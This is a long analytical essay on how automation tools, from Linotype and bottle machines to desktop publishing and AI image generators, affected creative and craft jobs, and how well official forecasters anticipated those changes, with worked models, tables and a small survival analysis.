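Illustrators report more harm than one would expect from the sales figures alone. In a Society of Authors survey that CEPIC cites, 26% of illustrators said they had lost work because of AI by early 2024, and 37% said their income had fallen. A survey by the booking site Book An Artist found that 54.6% of visual artists feared losing income. That fear may be well founded, but the figure doesn't measure actual losses.

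The 26% can't be generalised to all illustrators, because it comes from members of an organisation who chose to answer a survey. An illustrator who has just lost a client to AI has a strong reason to reply, while one with plenty of work may not bother, which would make the harm look more common than it is. People who have already given up illustration may no longer be members, which would make it look less common. Without a random sample, nobody can tell which error is larger.

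Such surveys also cannot establish the cause of a loss. Clients who stop calling seldom explain why, and illustrators lost commissions before 2022 too. Without a comparison group, a survey cannot show how many would have lost work anyway. But surveys can cover private commissions, which do not pass through any platform. CEPIC mentions a French photographer who lost a €15,000 campaign to an agency that made all its pictures with AI, a loss that no study of a stock library would have recorded.

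The surveys and the market studies can both be right, because a market can grow while a quarter of the people in it suffer heavy losses. Total sales rose on the marketplace while sales of pictures made without AI fell by about a third. Total revenue also rose on Mihuashi, but the averages do not show whether some artists lost their regular customers while others gained many new ones.

Pay across the arts held up in the first years after 2022. Artistic occupations with many tasks that language models could help with did not lose earnings relative to those with few. The evidence on employment was mixed, though some estimates suggested slower growth in the more exposed occupations. Working hours changed more clearly than pay. These comparisons are evidence against a sudden collapse, but they don't show how illustrators fared. They rank occupations by what language models can do, whereas illustrators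 compete with image generators. An average for a whole occupation can also hide losses in one part of it.

### Four years into the phase

The semi-automated phase in stock illustration began in 2022, when AI pictures first went on sale and the price of a commissioned anime drawing fell on the art commission platform Mihuashi. The phase has lasted about four years so far, and its full length is not yet known.

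The employment rule can't give a date for the end of stock illustration, because nobody counts stock illustrators separately and most contributors are not employees. The closest measure is the number of people uploading pictures made without AI, which fell 22%, far short of the rule's 90%.

The removal rule is hard to apply for a different reason. It depends on whether someone who makes pictures with AI counts as an illustrator. Contributors already sell abstract backgrounds that nobody drew, but someone still has to write the prompt, choose the best result, label it as AI and add search terms. If that person counts as an illustrator, the semi-automated phase continues even for the simplest pictures. If not, people without an illustrator's skills have taken over part of the trade, and customers who generate their own pictures may be taking over more of it.

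## Why can prices fall long before jobs do, and what ends the phase?

Jobs in a trade disappear only when labour per unit shrinks faster than the number of units sold grows. If lower prices attract many new customers, that may not happen until the tool needs very little human help, and by then prices have already fallen most of the way.

### A small model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Before the tool arrives, a unit costs 1, all of it for human work. Afterwards the human work in each unit costs h and the tool costs m, so the price is h + m. Customers buy (h + m)^(−e) units, where e is the price elasticity of demand. The amount of human work the trade needs is the human work per unit times the number of units:

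Human work = h × (h + m)^(−e)

The table uses a tool cost of 0.05 and compares elastic demand (e = 2) with inelastic demand (e = 0.5).

| Human cost per unit (h) | Price | Units sold, e = 2 | Human work, e = 2 | Human work, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the tool) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 1.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 0.16 |
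| 0.01 | 0.06 | 278 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

With elastic demand, total human work has grown fivefold by the time the price has fallen by 90%. After that, the tool's own cost keeps the price from falling much further. Cutting the human work in each unit (h) by 80%, from 0.05 to 0.01, then less than triples sales, so total human work falls.

Human work peaks at h = m/(e − 1), when labour makes up 1/e of the price. With an elasticity e of 2, saving labour therefore creates jobs while labour makes up more than half of the price, and cuts them once it makes up less. With an elasticity of 1 or less, there is no peak, and human work falls from the start.

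Where demand is elastic, then, jobs may be most plentiful shortly before they vanish. How soon they vanish after the peak depends on how the human cost falls. If it drops by 0.05 every year, human work peaks in year 19 and disappears in year 20. If it halves every two years, human work peaks after about nine years and takes another eight to return to its starting level. Someone counting jobs at the peak could not tell which way the cost was falling.

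The model leaves out several things that matter in real trades. It treats human cost as a measure of the number of jobs, but if pay rises, the same spending employs fewer people. It doesn't account for quality, although a better service may attract people who previously went without it, as EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out. It also assumes that competition passes every saving on to customers, that customers don't switch to rival products, and that they respond to later price cuts as strongly as to the first.

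### When customers have enough

The last of these assumptions is the least realistic. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains why the elasticity of demand tends to fall as a product gets cheaper. People have many possible uses for cloth, and they buy it for every use that is worth more to them than the price. Suppose the values of these uses are spread evenly between $0 and $10 a yard. At $8 a yard, cloth is still too expensive for most uses, and a 1% price cut raises sales by 4%. At $5 it raises them by 1%, and at $2 by only 0.25%.

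Bessen's model has no tool cost, so the price falls as fast as labour per unit does. When output per worker rises by 1%, employment changes by e − 1 percent, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Jobs therefore grow until e drops below 1, and then decline. Bessen estimated e for three American industries near the beginning and end of their histories.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
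|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen acknowledges that these estimates are very rough. The model follows actual demand closely, but that is a weak test because prices fell and consumption rose for most of the period. The change in direction is easier to believe than the exact figures. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more people. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers weaving broad cloth in the United States fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, partly because of imports.

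Jobs can therefore peak because the price stops falling once little labour is left to save, or because customers have enough and stop buying more when the price falls. In a trade that faces both, jobs will peak earlier than the small model suggests.

Demand affects jobs only while people still do some of the work. For example, the number of paralegals grew when law firms began using software to search documents for evidence. Bessen notes that once machines replace people completely, even very elastic demand creates no jobs in the occupation.

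### Two generations of bottle machines

Glass bottle making is a good test of these ideas because Barnett recorded both a semi-automatic and an automatic stage. In the semi-automatic stage, the number of hand blowers rose by half while the machines were taking over wide-mouth jars and bottles, which at first sight looks like a case of elastic demand.

Barnett points to a growing taste for glass packaging and higher consumption of bottled goods such as beer as reasons for the growth in output. Cheaper bottles were not the main reason. His figures show that between 1899 and 1904, output of the three classes of ware that the machines could make rose by 48%, while output of the four classes that people still blew by hand rose by 55%. If lower prices had caused the growth, the first group should have grown faster. A forecaster who saw employment rising alongside the machines could easily have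 concluded that the machines were creating jobs.

The automatic machines that followed displaced both the hand blowers and the people running the semi-automatic machines.

| Year | Hand blowers | Semi-automatic machine operators | Output (gross, or 144 bottles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 12 million |
| 1917 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 24 million |
| 1924 | 1,000 | 300 | 18 million |

By 1924 automatic machines tended by about 1,500 people made some 90% of all bottles. The industry no longer needed nine tenths of the 8,000 or more unskilled helpers, mostly boys, who had worked in the trade in 1905.

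Hand blowers' jobs were plentiful just before the decline. The skilled workforce in union factories reached 9,627 in 1907, and employers were so short of blowers that they won the right to train one apprentice for every ten journeymen instead of one for every fifteen. By 1909 the workforce had fallen to 7,005, partly because of a depression in the trade.

The number of semi-automatic machine operators reversed even more sharply, doubling between 1905 and 1917 and then falling by 85% in seven years. The remaining human task was to gather molten glass and bring it to the machine. From about 1917, manufacturers installed devices that fed in the glass automatically and made about twice as many bottles as the best semi-automatic machine. About a third of the operators took jobs watching these devices, for little more than an unskilled labourer's wage.

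In bottle making, jobs fell well before prices did. In 1906 the Owens company put the labour cost of a gross of pint beer bottles at 10 cents on its automatic machine, against $1.47 by hand, a saving of 93%. By 1914 the company and its licensees had passed on only a small part of that saving to buyers. Prices are therefore an unreliable warning of job losses where a few firms control the tool.

### Barnett's general account

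Barnett studied the displacement of skill, meaning the loss of the chance to sell a skill for what it would have earned without the machine. By this definition, a blower who becomes a labourer in the same factory is displaced even if never unemployed. The extent of displacement depends on how fast the machine spreads, how easily workers can move within the trade, how much demand grows when prices fall, how much labour the machine saves, and how useful the old skill is in running it.

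| Machine | Hand workers matched by one machine worker | Demand for the product | Who ran the machine | Displacement of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Grew, partly because of lower costs | Mostly printers | Small after the first years |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 in later versions | Grew, mostly for other reasons | Skilled glass workers, including some blowers | Small |
| Stone planer | 8 | Did not grow | Few stonecutters | Large |
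| Owens automatic bottle machine | 18 in later versions | Grew, mostly for other reasons | Unskilled attendants | Very large |

Barnett gave most weight to how much labour a machine saves and how quickly it spreads to new products. Both can be very large, whereas growth in demand and workers' ability to move are usually more limited. In the bottle trade, output doubled between 1905 and 1917, but by then one attendant could replace eighteen blowers. Four machines are not enough to establish a general law, though, and all four entered American trades with long-established unions.

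Earlier economists had hoped that machines would spread slowly enough for a trade to shrink through retirement. Barnett found that slow adoption protects skilled workers only if the trade stops recruiting and displaced workers can take the remaining jobs. But an employer usually converted a whole plant at once, and many of its glassblowers could not or would not take jobs elsewhere, so other factories trained apprentices. The trade kept taking in newcomers during most of the period over which its skilled workforce fell by more than half.

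The machine's running costs helped determine who got the finishing work. A Linotype cost about as much to own, house and power whether its operator was fast or slow, so employers gained from paying for a printer, who could produce more with it. The output of an Owens machine did not depend on its attendant at all, so manufacturers had no reason to pay for a blower, who in 1905 earned three to four times as much as an unskilled labourer.

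### The value of the last human step

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a similar effect within a single job. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used it in 1993 to describe production in which one bad step can ruin everything else. In such a job, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied rather than added to give the quality of the result.

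Suppose a job has four tasks, and a worker spends two hours of an eight-hour day on each. Each hour adds one point of quality to a task, and output is the product of the four scores, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A machine then takes over two of the tasks at a quality of 1.5, lower than the worker's 2. The worker can now spend four hours on each of the other two, so output rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 × 4 = 36. An employer may pay more for this worker than before, even though a machine does half the tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the labour economist David Autor, who made the general point in 2015 that automating some steps raises "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

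A firm has the strongest incentive to automate a worker's last remaining task, however valuable that task has become. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines a firm that could automate one task for $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm must still pay the worker afterwards, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. A reader of the essay concluded that workers whose tasks are automated one by one would keep gaining value until they suddenly lost it. Jobs with only a few tasks are vulnerable from the start, which may be why the elevator operator, who mainly did one thing, is the only occupation in the 1950 census whose disappearance Bessen attributes largely to automation.

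Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give another reason why human steps may disappear several at a time. They model a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row before a person checks the result. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra check, but it makes a failure somewhere along the way more likely.

Suppose, for example, that a report takes three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and a failed attempt adds only the time for another check. If the tool succeeds at each step half the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes on average. A single check at the end takes 80, because all three steps succeed together only one time in eight. If the tool succeeds nine times in ten, checking every step takes 33 minutes and a single check takes 14. The single check becomes faster once the success rate passes about 58%, so the person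 keeps checking every step until the tool improves beyond that point, when two of the three checks become unnecessary.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on how people use AI, and found that AI-executed steps occur next to each other more often than by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the ones whose neighbouring steps it also did. AI did fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered through a workflow. For many occupations the researchers had to generate the order of tasks with a language model, but they got similar results from business processes that practitioners had put in order. The evidence supports the idea that neighbouring steps matter, but it does not show how quickly whole jobs disappear.

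The last human tasks could also disappear slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which accumulating data allows firms to automate more tasks. Even if the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly. If that share fell from 10% to 5% between year 10 and year 20, for example, the next halving might take another 20 years. This result is about the whole economy, so specialists in some tasks may still lose their work within years while a few other tasks remain with people for decades.

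### Which part of the job goes first

Two tools that take over equal shares of a job can have opposite effects on the people doing it. An example in lecture slides from MIT (2026) is an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. If the lost tasks were the ones that needed expertise, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises while wages stay flat or fall. If they were the simple tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so wages rise while employment stays flat or falls.

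This reasoning comes from David Autor and Neil Thompson's study of American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost many of their simpler tasks to computers. According to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, their numbers fell by a third but their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%. In taxi driving, by contrast, satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets much less valuable, more people began driving passengers for money, and pay fell.

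Typesetting went through both changes. With the Linotype, printers still decided where lines ended, and they kept the job at good wages. Computers later took over those decisions and left only the typing, which reporters did as part of their own job. Autor and Thompson's reasoning might suggest that the number of typesetters would instead have grown as less skilled people entered the trade. Once a task needs so little expertise that the customer can do it, the growth in the number of people doing it may occur entirely outside the old occupation.

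### What ends a phase

A phase ends when the machine is reliable enough that the product no longer depends on the operator. The Owens machine reached this point early. It drew the right amount of glass from the tank, and its bottles were more uniform in weight and capacity than a skilled blower's. But a machine rarely becomes reliable for every product at once. The Owens machine could make heavy bottles from the start, but manufacturers did not fully succeed with light prescription bottles until 1915, so some blowers kept their jobs for another ten years.

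Easy checking can end a phase even when the tool still makes mistakes. Newspaper computers did not prevent typing errors, but the screen terminal let an editor correct them in seconds, without a printer's help. Checking is easiest for someone who already knows what the result should be. A reporter can easily spot a wrong word in their own story, whereas a planning board may not notice that a rendering shows a building one storey too low. The person who still makes the rendering is therefore there as much to vouch for its accuracy as to produce it.

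When customers can use a tool themselves, it ends the specialist's job even though a person still does the work. Faster tools make this more likely, because explaining a task to a specialist takes just as long when the task itself gets quicker. Suppose a page takes ten hours to lay out, a desktop publisher charges $30 an hour, and the customer is a designer whose time costs $40 an hour. If the designer needs half an hour to explain the page, hiring the desktop publisher costs $320, compared with $400 for the designer to do the layout. If software cuts the layout to one hour, hiring the desktop publisher costs $50 and the designer can do it for $40, even though the desktop publisher still charges less per hour.

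Finally, a phase can end when customers move to a new medium or a different product. Readers and advertisers left print for the web, and builders chose concrete over cut limestone. Demand can also disappear for reasons unrelated to technology. Prohibition, which began in 1920, cut American bottle production by a quarter and increased competition for the hand blowers' remaining work. In 1924 most of the hand blowers still working made cologne and toilet-water bottles, in varied shapes and small batches.

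## Did forecasters at the time see the end coming?

Forecasters mostly did not see the end coming. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of typesetting machine operators to grow by 14% between 1988 and 2000, but it fell by 66%. The bureau later expected the number of desktop publishers to grow by two thirds between 2000 and 2010, but it fell by about 40%. Its economists made both projections while the new tools were still spreading, so the projections give an idea of what a careful forecaster could see in the middle of a semi-automated phase. The economists also made large errors in the opposite direction, expecting machines to replace workers whose numbers then grew.

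### How the bureau projects jobs

The bureau first projects how many people each industry will employ. It then multiplies that number by the share of the industry's workers who will be in a given occupation, and adds up the results for all industries:

Jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (industry employment × the occupation's share)

Suppose an industry employs a million people, and 4% of them, or 40,000, are typesetters. If the industry grows by 10% and the share stays the same, the projection is 44,000 typesetters. If an analyst expects new technology to cut the share by a fifth, to 3.2%, the projection is 35,200. To project about 13,000, the analyst would have to cut the share by 70%.

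Analysts used their judgement to set these changes in occupations' shares, after studying past trends and the reasons for them. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) gives their guidelines, which classed a change of 5 to 9% as small, 10 to 19% as moderate, and 20% or more as significant. "Significant" could therefore mean either a modest loss of work or the near-disappearance of a trade.

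### The projections for 1988 to 2000

Alpert and Auyer, who worked at the bureau, checked the projections for 338 occupations with more than 25,000 workers in 1988. The table shows some of the occupations closest to the creative trades and several of the largest errors.

| Occupation | Workers in 1988 | Projected change by 2000 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typesetting machine operators | 39,000 | +14.3% | −66.3% |
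| Precision compositors and typesetters | 26,000 | −4.8% | −49.4% |
| Drafters | 319,000 | +12.2% | −7.3% |
| Word processors and typists | 985,000 | −6.2% | −51.1% |
| Service station attendants | 308,000 | +7.4% | −54.6% |
| Travel agents | 142,000 | +54.1% | −6.2% |
| Artists and commercial artists | 216,000 | +27.1% | +33.2% |
| Photographers | 94,000 | +17.5% | +35.3% |
| Proofreaders | 33,000 | −7.4% | +32.3% |
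| Hand packers | 635,000 | −11.8% | +60.5% |

Alpert and Auyer measured each error as the gap between the projected and actual number of workers, divided by the actual number. The bureau had projected 45,000 typesetting machine operators, but there were 13,000, an error of 239%. That was the largest of the 338 errors and about ten times the average of 23%.

To find the source of the errors, they recalculated each projection in two ways. The error for typesetting machine operators was still 186% with the correct industry employment and the projected shares, but only 14% with the projected industry employment and the correct shares. The bureau had therefore judged the growth of the typesetters' industries fairly well but had not foreseen how few typesetters those industries would need. The average error for all occupations shows the same pattern with a smaller gap, at 22.6% with the projected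 shares and 9.3% with the correct ones.

The typesetters' decline was especially hard to see in the base year, 1988, because employment in typesetting shops was still rising. An analyst who checked the latest figures for damage from desktop publishing would have found growth.

Forecasters also underestimated some tools they knew about. As early as 1983, the bureau expected computer-aided design to severely limit growth in drafting jobs. Yet it projected that the number of drafters would grow by 12% from 1988 to 2000, and the number fell by 7%. The bureau also expected office automation to slow the growth of secretarial and typing jobs, but it overestimated the number of those jobs in 2000 by more than a million. Secretaries began to work for several managers at once, and managers did more of their own word processing and filing.

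Service station attendants and travel agents lost work to their customers, who began to pump their own petrol and book their own trips. Alpert and Auyer point out that nobody at the bureau in 1988 anticipated online travel services. The projection for travel agents correctly assumed that people would travel more, but rising demand did not help the agents once travellers could book for themselves.

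The bureau had projected a decline for only 32 of the 106 occupations that shrank. Its projections of decline still had some value. It expected 51 occupations to shrink by 4% or more, and 25 of them (49%) did, about twice the 26% rate among all 338 occupations. Of the 287 occupations for which it did not project such a decline, 62, or about one in five, had one anyway.

### Five projections for desktop publishers

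The Bureau of Labor Statistics at first expected desktop publishing to grow quickly. In its projections from 1998, desktop publishing specialists were the fifth-fastest-growing occupation in the country, behind four kinds of computer specialist. Hecker (2001), in *Occupational employment projections to 2010*, projected that their number would grow from 38,000 to 63,000 by 2010. According to the bureau, there were 22,600 that year.

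| Starting year | Desktop publishers | Projection | A later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 26,000 | 44,000 in 2008 (+73%) | 32,000 in 2006 |
| 2000 | 38,000 | 63,000 in 2010 (+67%) | 22,600 in 2010 |
| 2006 | 32,000 | Little or no change by 2016 | 22,600 in 2010 |
| 2010 | 22,600 | 19,200 in 2020 (−15%) | 4,600 in 2025 |
| 2025 | 4,600 | 4,000 in 2035 (−14%) | Not yet known |

The 1998 figure comes from an older classification of occupations, so the change of definition may explain part of the jump to 38,000 in 2000. If 38,000 was the peak, employment had fallen by 88% by 2025, still slightly short of the 90% that the employment rule requires.

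By Alpert and Auyer's measure, the error for 2010 was 179%. Among the 338 occupations in the earlier round, only typesetting machine operators had a larger error. The bureau never published a score for the 2010 forecast. *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) explains that the bureau left occupations out of its evaluations for 2006, 2008 and 2010 entirely because of changes in the classification.

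The recession of 2007–09 explains only a little of the error. The bureau's projections assume a healthy economy, and Hecker expected total employment to grow by 15% over the decade, but it fell slightly. Raising the 2010 count of desktop publishers by 15% to allow for this gives 26,000, which is still far below 63,000. The bureau also stopped counting second jobs in 2008, which may have lowered the later figures somewhat.

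The later projections are more troubling because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had by then identified the cause. In its outlook for 2006 to 2016, the bureau wrote that specialists were less needed because other workers were learning desktop publishing, yet it expected little or no change in the number of specialists. In its outlook for 2010 to 2020, it gave further reasons for decline: better software let people outside the printing trade make their own materials, some layout tasks could run automatically, and employers might send work abroad.

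On these grounds the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a fall of 15% by 2020, or 1.6% a year. The actual fall between 2010 and 2025 averaged about 10% a year. The Bureau was right about the cause and direction of the change but greatly underestimated its speed.

The latest Bureau of Labor Statistics projection, a further 14% fall by 2035, is about as mild as the one from 2010. The record of past projections is a reason to expect a faster decline. But only a small part of the trade remains, and employers who still pay for a specialist after forty years may have good reasons to continue.

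### Were the typesetters only renamed?

The largest error of the 1988–2000 round may be partly due to a change of job title. The two typesetting occupations fell from 65,000 workers in 1988 to 26,000 in 2000, but Hecker counted 38,000 desktop publishers in 2000. Together that makes 64,000, almost the same as the 1988 total, so perhaps the work had hardly shrunk and the people doing it had a new title.

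*Prepress Worker*, a reference entry on the trade, describes desktop publishers doing the typesetting as well as the page layout. A compositor who switched from a phototypesetter to a Macintosh could therefore have moved from the official category for typesetters to the one for desktop publishers while working in the same office.

But the 26,000 typesetters and 38,000 desktop publishers cannot be added together, because the first figure uses the old occupational classification and the second uses a new one introduced in 2000. Hecker warns that occupations in the two systems are not comparable. The typesetter figure for 2000 is also an estimate, which Alpert and Auyer made by applying 1998 occupational shares to 2000 industry employment. Someone who set type on a personal computer could therefore appear in both numbers.

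The figures for 1998 are safer to add together, because one classification covered everybody that year. There were 27,000 typesetters and 26,000 desktop publishing specialists, or 53,000 people. That is 18% below the 65,000 typesetters of 1988, a decline well short of a collapse.

The bureau projected that the two typesetting occupations would have 70,000 workers in 2000. The size of the error depends on how many desktop publishers one counts as typesetters.

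| Who counts as a typesetter | Number | Error of the 70,000 projection |
|---|---|---|
| The two typesetting occupations, 2000 | 26,000 | 169% |
| Typesetters and half of the desktop publishers, 1998 | 40,000 | 75% |
| Typesetters and all of the desktop publishers, 1998 | 53,000 | 32% |
| Typesetters and desktop publishers, 2000, mixed classifications | 64,000 | 9% |

An error of 32% is about average for occupations with 25,000 to 50,000 workers, so by this count the bureau's worst projection becomes an ordinary one. But the figure is probably too low. Desktop publishers also took over the work of the people who pasted type and pictures onto boards, so only part of their growth replaced typesetters. Not all typesetters were reclassified as desktop publishers, either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics currently classifies digital and photographic typesetting under prepress technicians. An error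 between a third and three quarters seems most likely, though the counts aren't enough to determine it.

The counts also cannot show whether the same people held the jobs before and after, because they measure only how many people did a kind of work. A typesetter who lost a job in 1990 did not benefit when a nearby firm hired a younger desktop publisher.

The new title mainly meant that a forecaster would make the same error in a later decade. In 2000, someone who counted both groups together could reasonably have concluded that the computer had changed typesetting without destroying it. Ten years later, the number of desktop publishers had fallen by two fifths, and by 2025 hardly any were left. An occupation that has just absorbed another's work can look secure because it is growing, but the growth may end as soon as there is no more work to take over.

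### Workers whom machines were supposed to replace

The bureau overestimated automation about as much in warehouses and factories. It expected machines to reduce the number of hand packers by 12%, but the number rose by 61%, which was 459,000 more workers than projected. For machine operators, assemblers, drivers and labourers as a whole, it projected 1% growth, and employment grew by 14%. Part of the gap arose because total employment also grew faster than the bureau expected, but Alpert and Auyer conclude that the main reason was that the bureau overestimated automation. Half of the 20 occupations that it expected to lose the most jobs gained jobs instead.

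Cashiers are a similar case. The bureau expected barcode scanners to hold growth in the number of cashiers to 13%, but it reached 42%. Scanners saved less than a fifth of the time at the checkout, which was not enough to offset the growth of shops, at least in those years.

Some creative workers did better than expected too. The number of photographers grew twice as fast as the bureau had projected, and the number of commercial artists slightly exceeded its projection. Proofreaders worked on the same pages as typesetters, but their number rose by a third when the bureau had expected a small decline. Typesetting was therefore a very poor guide to how these other occupations involved in producing printed pages would fare in the 1990s.

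One possible explanation for the difference is that other people could take over some jobs but not others. A manager can type a letter and a traveller can book a flight, but a customer who orders a box of goods cannot pack it. The bureau may have paid too much attention to what machines could do and too little to whether a better tool would let somebody else do the job. This explanation fits several of the largest errors, but it was devised after the fact from a handful of cases and does not cover all of them. The number of garment sewing machine operators fell by 52% instead of the projected 14%, mostly because clothing production moved abroad faster than the bureau expected.

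### How far the worst errors can be generalised

The worst of 338 projections will look bad even if the forecasters are competent. Employment is also harder to project in small occupations, such as typesetting machine operators. The average error was 33% for occupations with 25,000 to 50,000 workers, compared with 15% for those with more than 600,000.

The error measure also makes missed declines look worse than missed growth. It divides the gap by the actual number of workers, so a projection that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high has no limit. Hand packers have an error of 45% and typesetting machine operators 239%. As a share of each occupation's 1988 workforce, the gaps are 72% and 81%. By this measure the typesetters are not the worst case, since the number of management analysts grew by 140% when the bureau had projected 35%, a gap of 105%.

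The bureau's projections were cautious across the whole list. It projected growth of 10% to 20% for a third of the occupations, but only about half as many ended up in that range. Far more than expected either shrank or grew by over 30%. Alpert and Auyer attribute much of this to analysts' reluctance to project large changes in an occupation's share of an industry. In the early 1990s the bureau revised its guidelines, adding a category for "very large" changes of 50% or more.

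Later projections were better at predicting whether an occupation would grow or shrink. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, those for 2002 to 2012 were right for 84% of occupations. But they correctly identified which occupations would grow faster than the economy only 57% of the time. They still came closer than a simple benchmark for 17 of 22 broad groups of occupations, so a forecaster who ignores them is likely to do worse.

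Official forecasters underestimated automation for typesetters and overestimated it for hand packers, so neither case shows a general tendency. It therefore makes sense to widen the range around an official projection in both directions, especially for a small occupation with a new tool. Where the bureau already reports that other workers are learning the specialist's job, the example of the desktop publishers suggests widening it mostly downwards, though that is only one occupation.

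## How long did the phases last, and how much can so few cases tell a forecaster?

The completed phases lasted between about 4 and 82 years, and there are too few cases to say what is typical within that range. The median is 82 years by a standard survival estimate, but leaving out one case can reduce it to 7 years. In experiments, forecasts based on past cases have been more accurate than unaided judgement, though their errors were still large.

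### The dates side by side

The table gives two end dates for each phase: when the output no longer suffers without the specialist (the removal rule), and when about 90% of the specialists have gone (the employment rule). It also includes semi-automatic bottle machines, from outside the creative trades, as a comparison.

| Case | Start | End by the removal rule | End by the employment rule | Type of ending | Evidence |
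|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typesetting, New York newspapers | 1892 | 1974 (82 years) | After 1981 (more than 89 years) | Absorption by reporters | Good, except for national job counts |
| Desktop publishing | 1985 | About 1989 in design studios (4 years) | After 2025 (more than 40 years) | Absorption by designers and editors | Good job counts, loose removal date |
| Architectural rendering | 1995 | Not yet for final images (more than 31 years) | Unknown | Unfinished | Thin |
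| Stock illustration | 2022 | Not yet (more than 4 years) | Unknown | Unfinished | Good, but covers a short period |
| Semi-automatic bottle machines | 1898 | 1905 (7 years) | After 1924 (more than 26 years) | Replacement by an automatic machine | Good |

The desktop publishing date is vaguer than it looks, because 1989 stands for the late 1980s and applies only to design studios.

No case has a dated end under the employment rule. Typesetting has probably lost 90% of its people, but job titles changed too often for a continuous count to show when it reached that point. A forecaster can therefore calculate only with phases that ended under the removal rule.

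The seven-year figure for semi-automatic bottle machines counts only the years before their first automatic rival, the Owens machine, arrived. The number of semi-automatic operators doubled after that. Barnett counted only eight Owens machines in 1905–06, but they could make about an eighth of American bottles by 1909 and nearly half by 1917. If the phase is counted as ending in 1917, it lasted 19 years.

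The length of the typesetting phase depends on whether we measure the whole trade or each generation of equipment. Across the trade, it lasted 93 years, from the first large Linotype sales to the arrival of desktop publishing, or 82 if it ended with the newspaper printers in 1974. But each generation of equipment left people a different task, and two of the three tasks lasted only about a decade.

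| What people still did | Approximate dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Typed on the Linotype itself and ended the lines | 1892–1951 | 59 years |
| Punched tape and ended the lines with a width counter | 1951–1962 | 11 years |
| Retyped the text for a computer that ended the lines | 1962–1974 | 12 years |

These dates mark when the next tool began to take over the task, and many shops kept their older equipment long afterward. The 82-year figure measures how long newspapers needed printers for some part of the job. The shorter figures are a better guide for forecasting how long one kind of finishing work will last.

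### A survival estimate by hand

An average of the completed phases would ignore rendering and stock illustration, which have not ended. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps such cases in the calculation for as long as they have run. Whenever a phase ends, the method multiplies the estimated share of phases still running by

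1 − (phases ending at that length) / (phases that lasted at least that long)

All five phases lasted at least four years. Desktop publishing ended in year four, and the other four (80%) continued. Stock illustration is one of those four, but it is only in year four now, so it isn't counted after that because nobody knows how much longer it will last.

Three phases reached year seven, when the bottle machines' phase ended, so the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. Rendering drops out after year 31, leaving only typesetting. The estimate falls to zero when the typesetting phase ends in year 82.

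| Year | Phases that lasted this long | Phases that ended | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 53% |
| 82 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The median is year 82, the first year in which the estimate falls to half or less. This result is fragile because no phase in the data ended between year 7 and year 82. Leaving out one case at a time shows how much the median depends on individual cases.

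| Case left out | Median length |
|---|---|
| None | 82 years |
| Typesetting | 7 years |
| Desktop publishing | 82 years |
| Rendering | 7 years |
| Stock illustration | Anywhere from 7 to 82 years |
| Bottle machines | 82 years |

Leaving out rendering shortens the median by 75 years, even though that phase has not ended. Without stock illustration, the estimated share of phases still running is exactly half from year 7 to year 82, so any length in that range could be the median.

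The margin of error is also discouraging, because the estimate that 53% of phases last more than seven years has a 95% range of roughly 5% to 100% by the usual formula.

A simpler calculation uses only the number of completed phases. If the next phase is the same kind of case as the n earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any place when all n + 1 are ranked by length. The chance that it will be the shortest or the longest is therefore 2/(n + 1). With three completed phases, the chance is one half. A forecaster would need 19 completed phases to reduce it to one in ten.

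### How well does forecasting from past cases work?

Reference-class forecasting grew out of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on judgement. The forecaster starts from the results of similar past cases instead of the details of the new one. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, applied the idea to large projects, whose forecasts are often badly biased. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that outdated data and unsuitable models did not explain the errors well.

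A planner using the method collects the cost overruns of comparable projects, chooses an acceptable risk of overspending and raises the new estimate enough to keep the risk at that level. If 80 out of 100 earlier railways overran their budgets by 40% or less, a planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk adds 40%. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a British government publication, reports that traditional estimates often add a fixed 10% and describes the choice of that margin as arbitrary.

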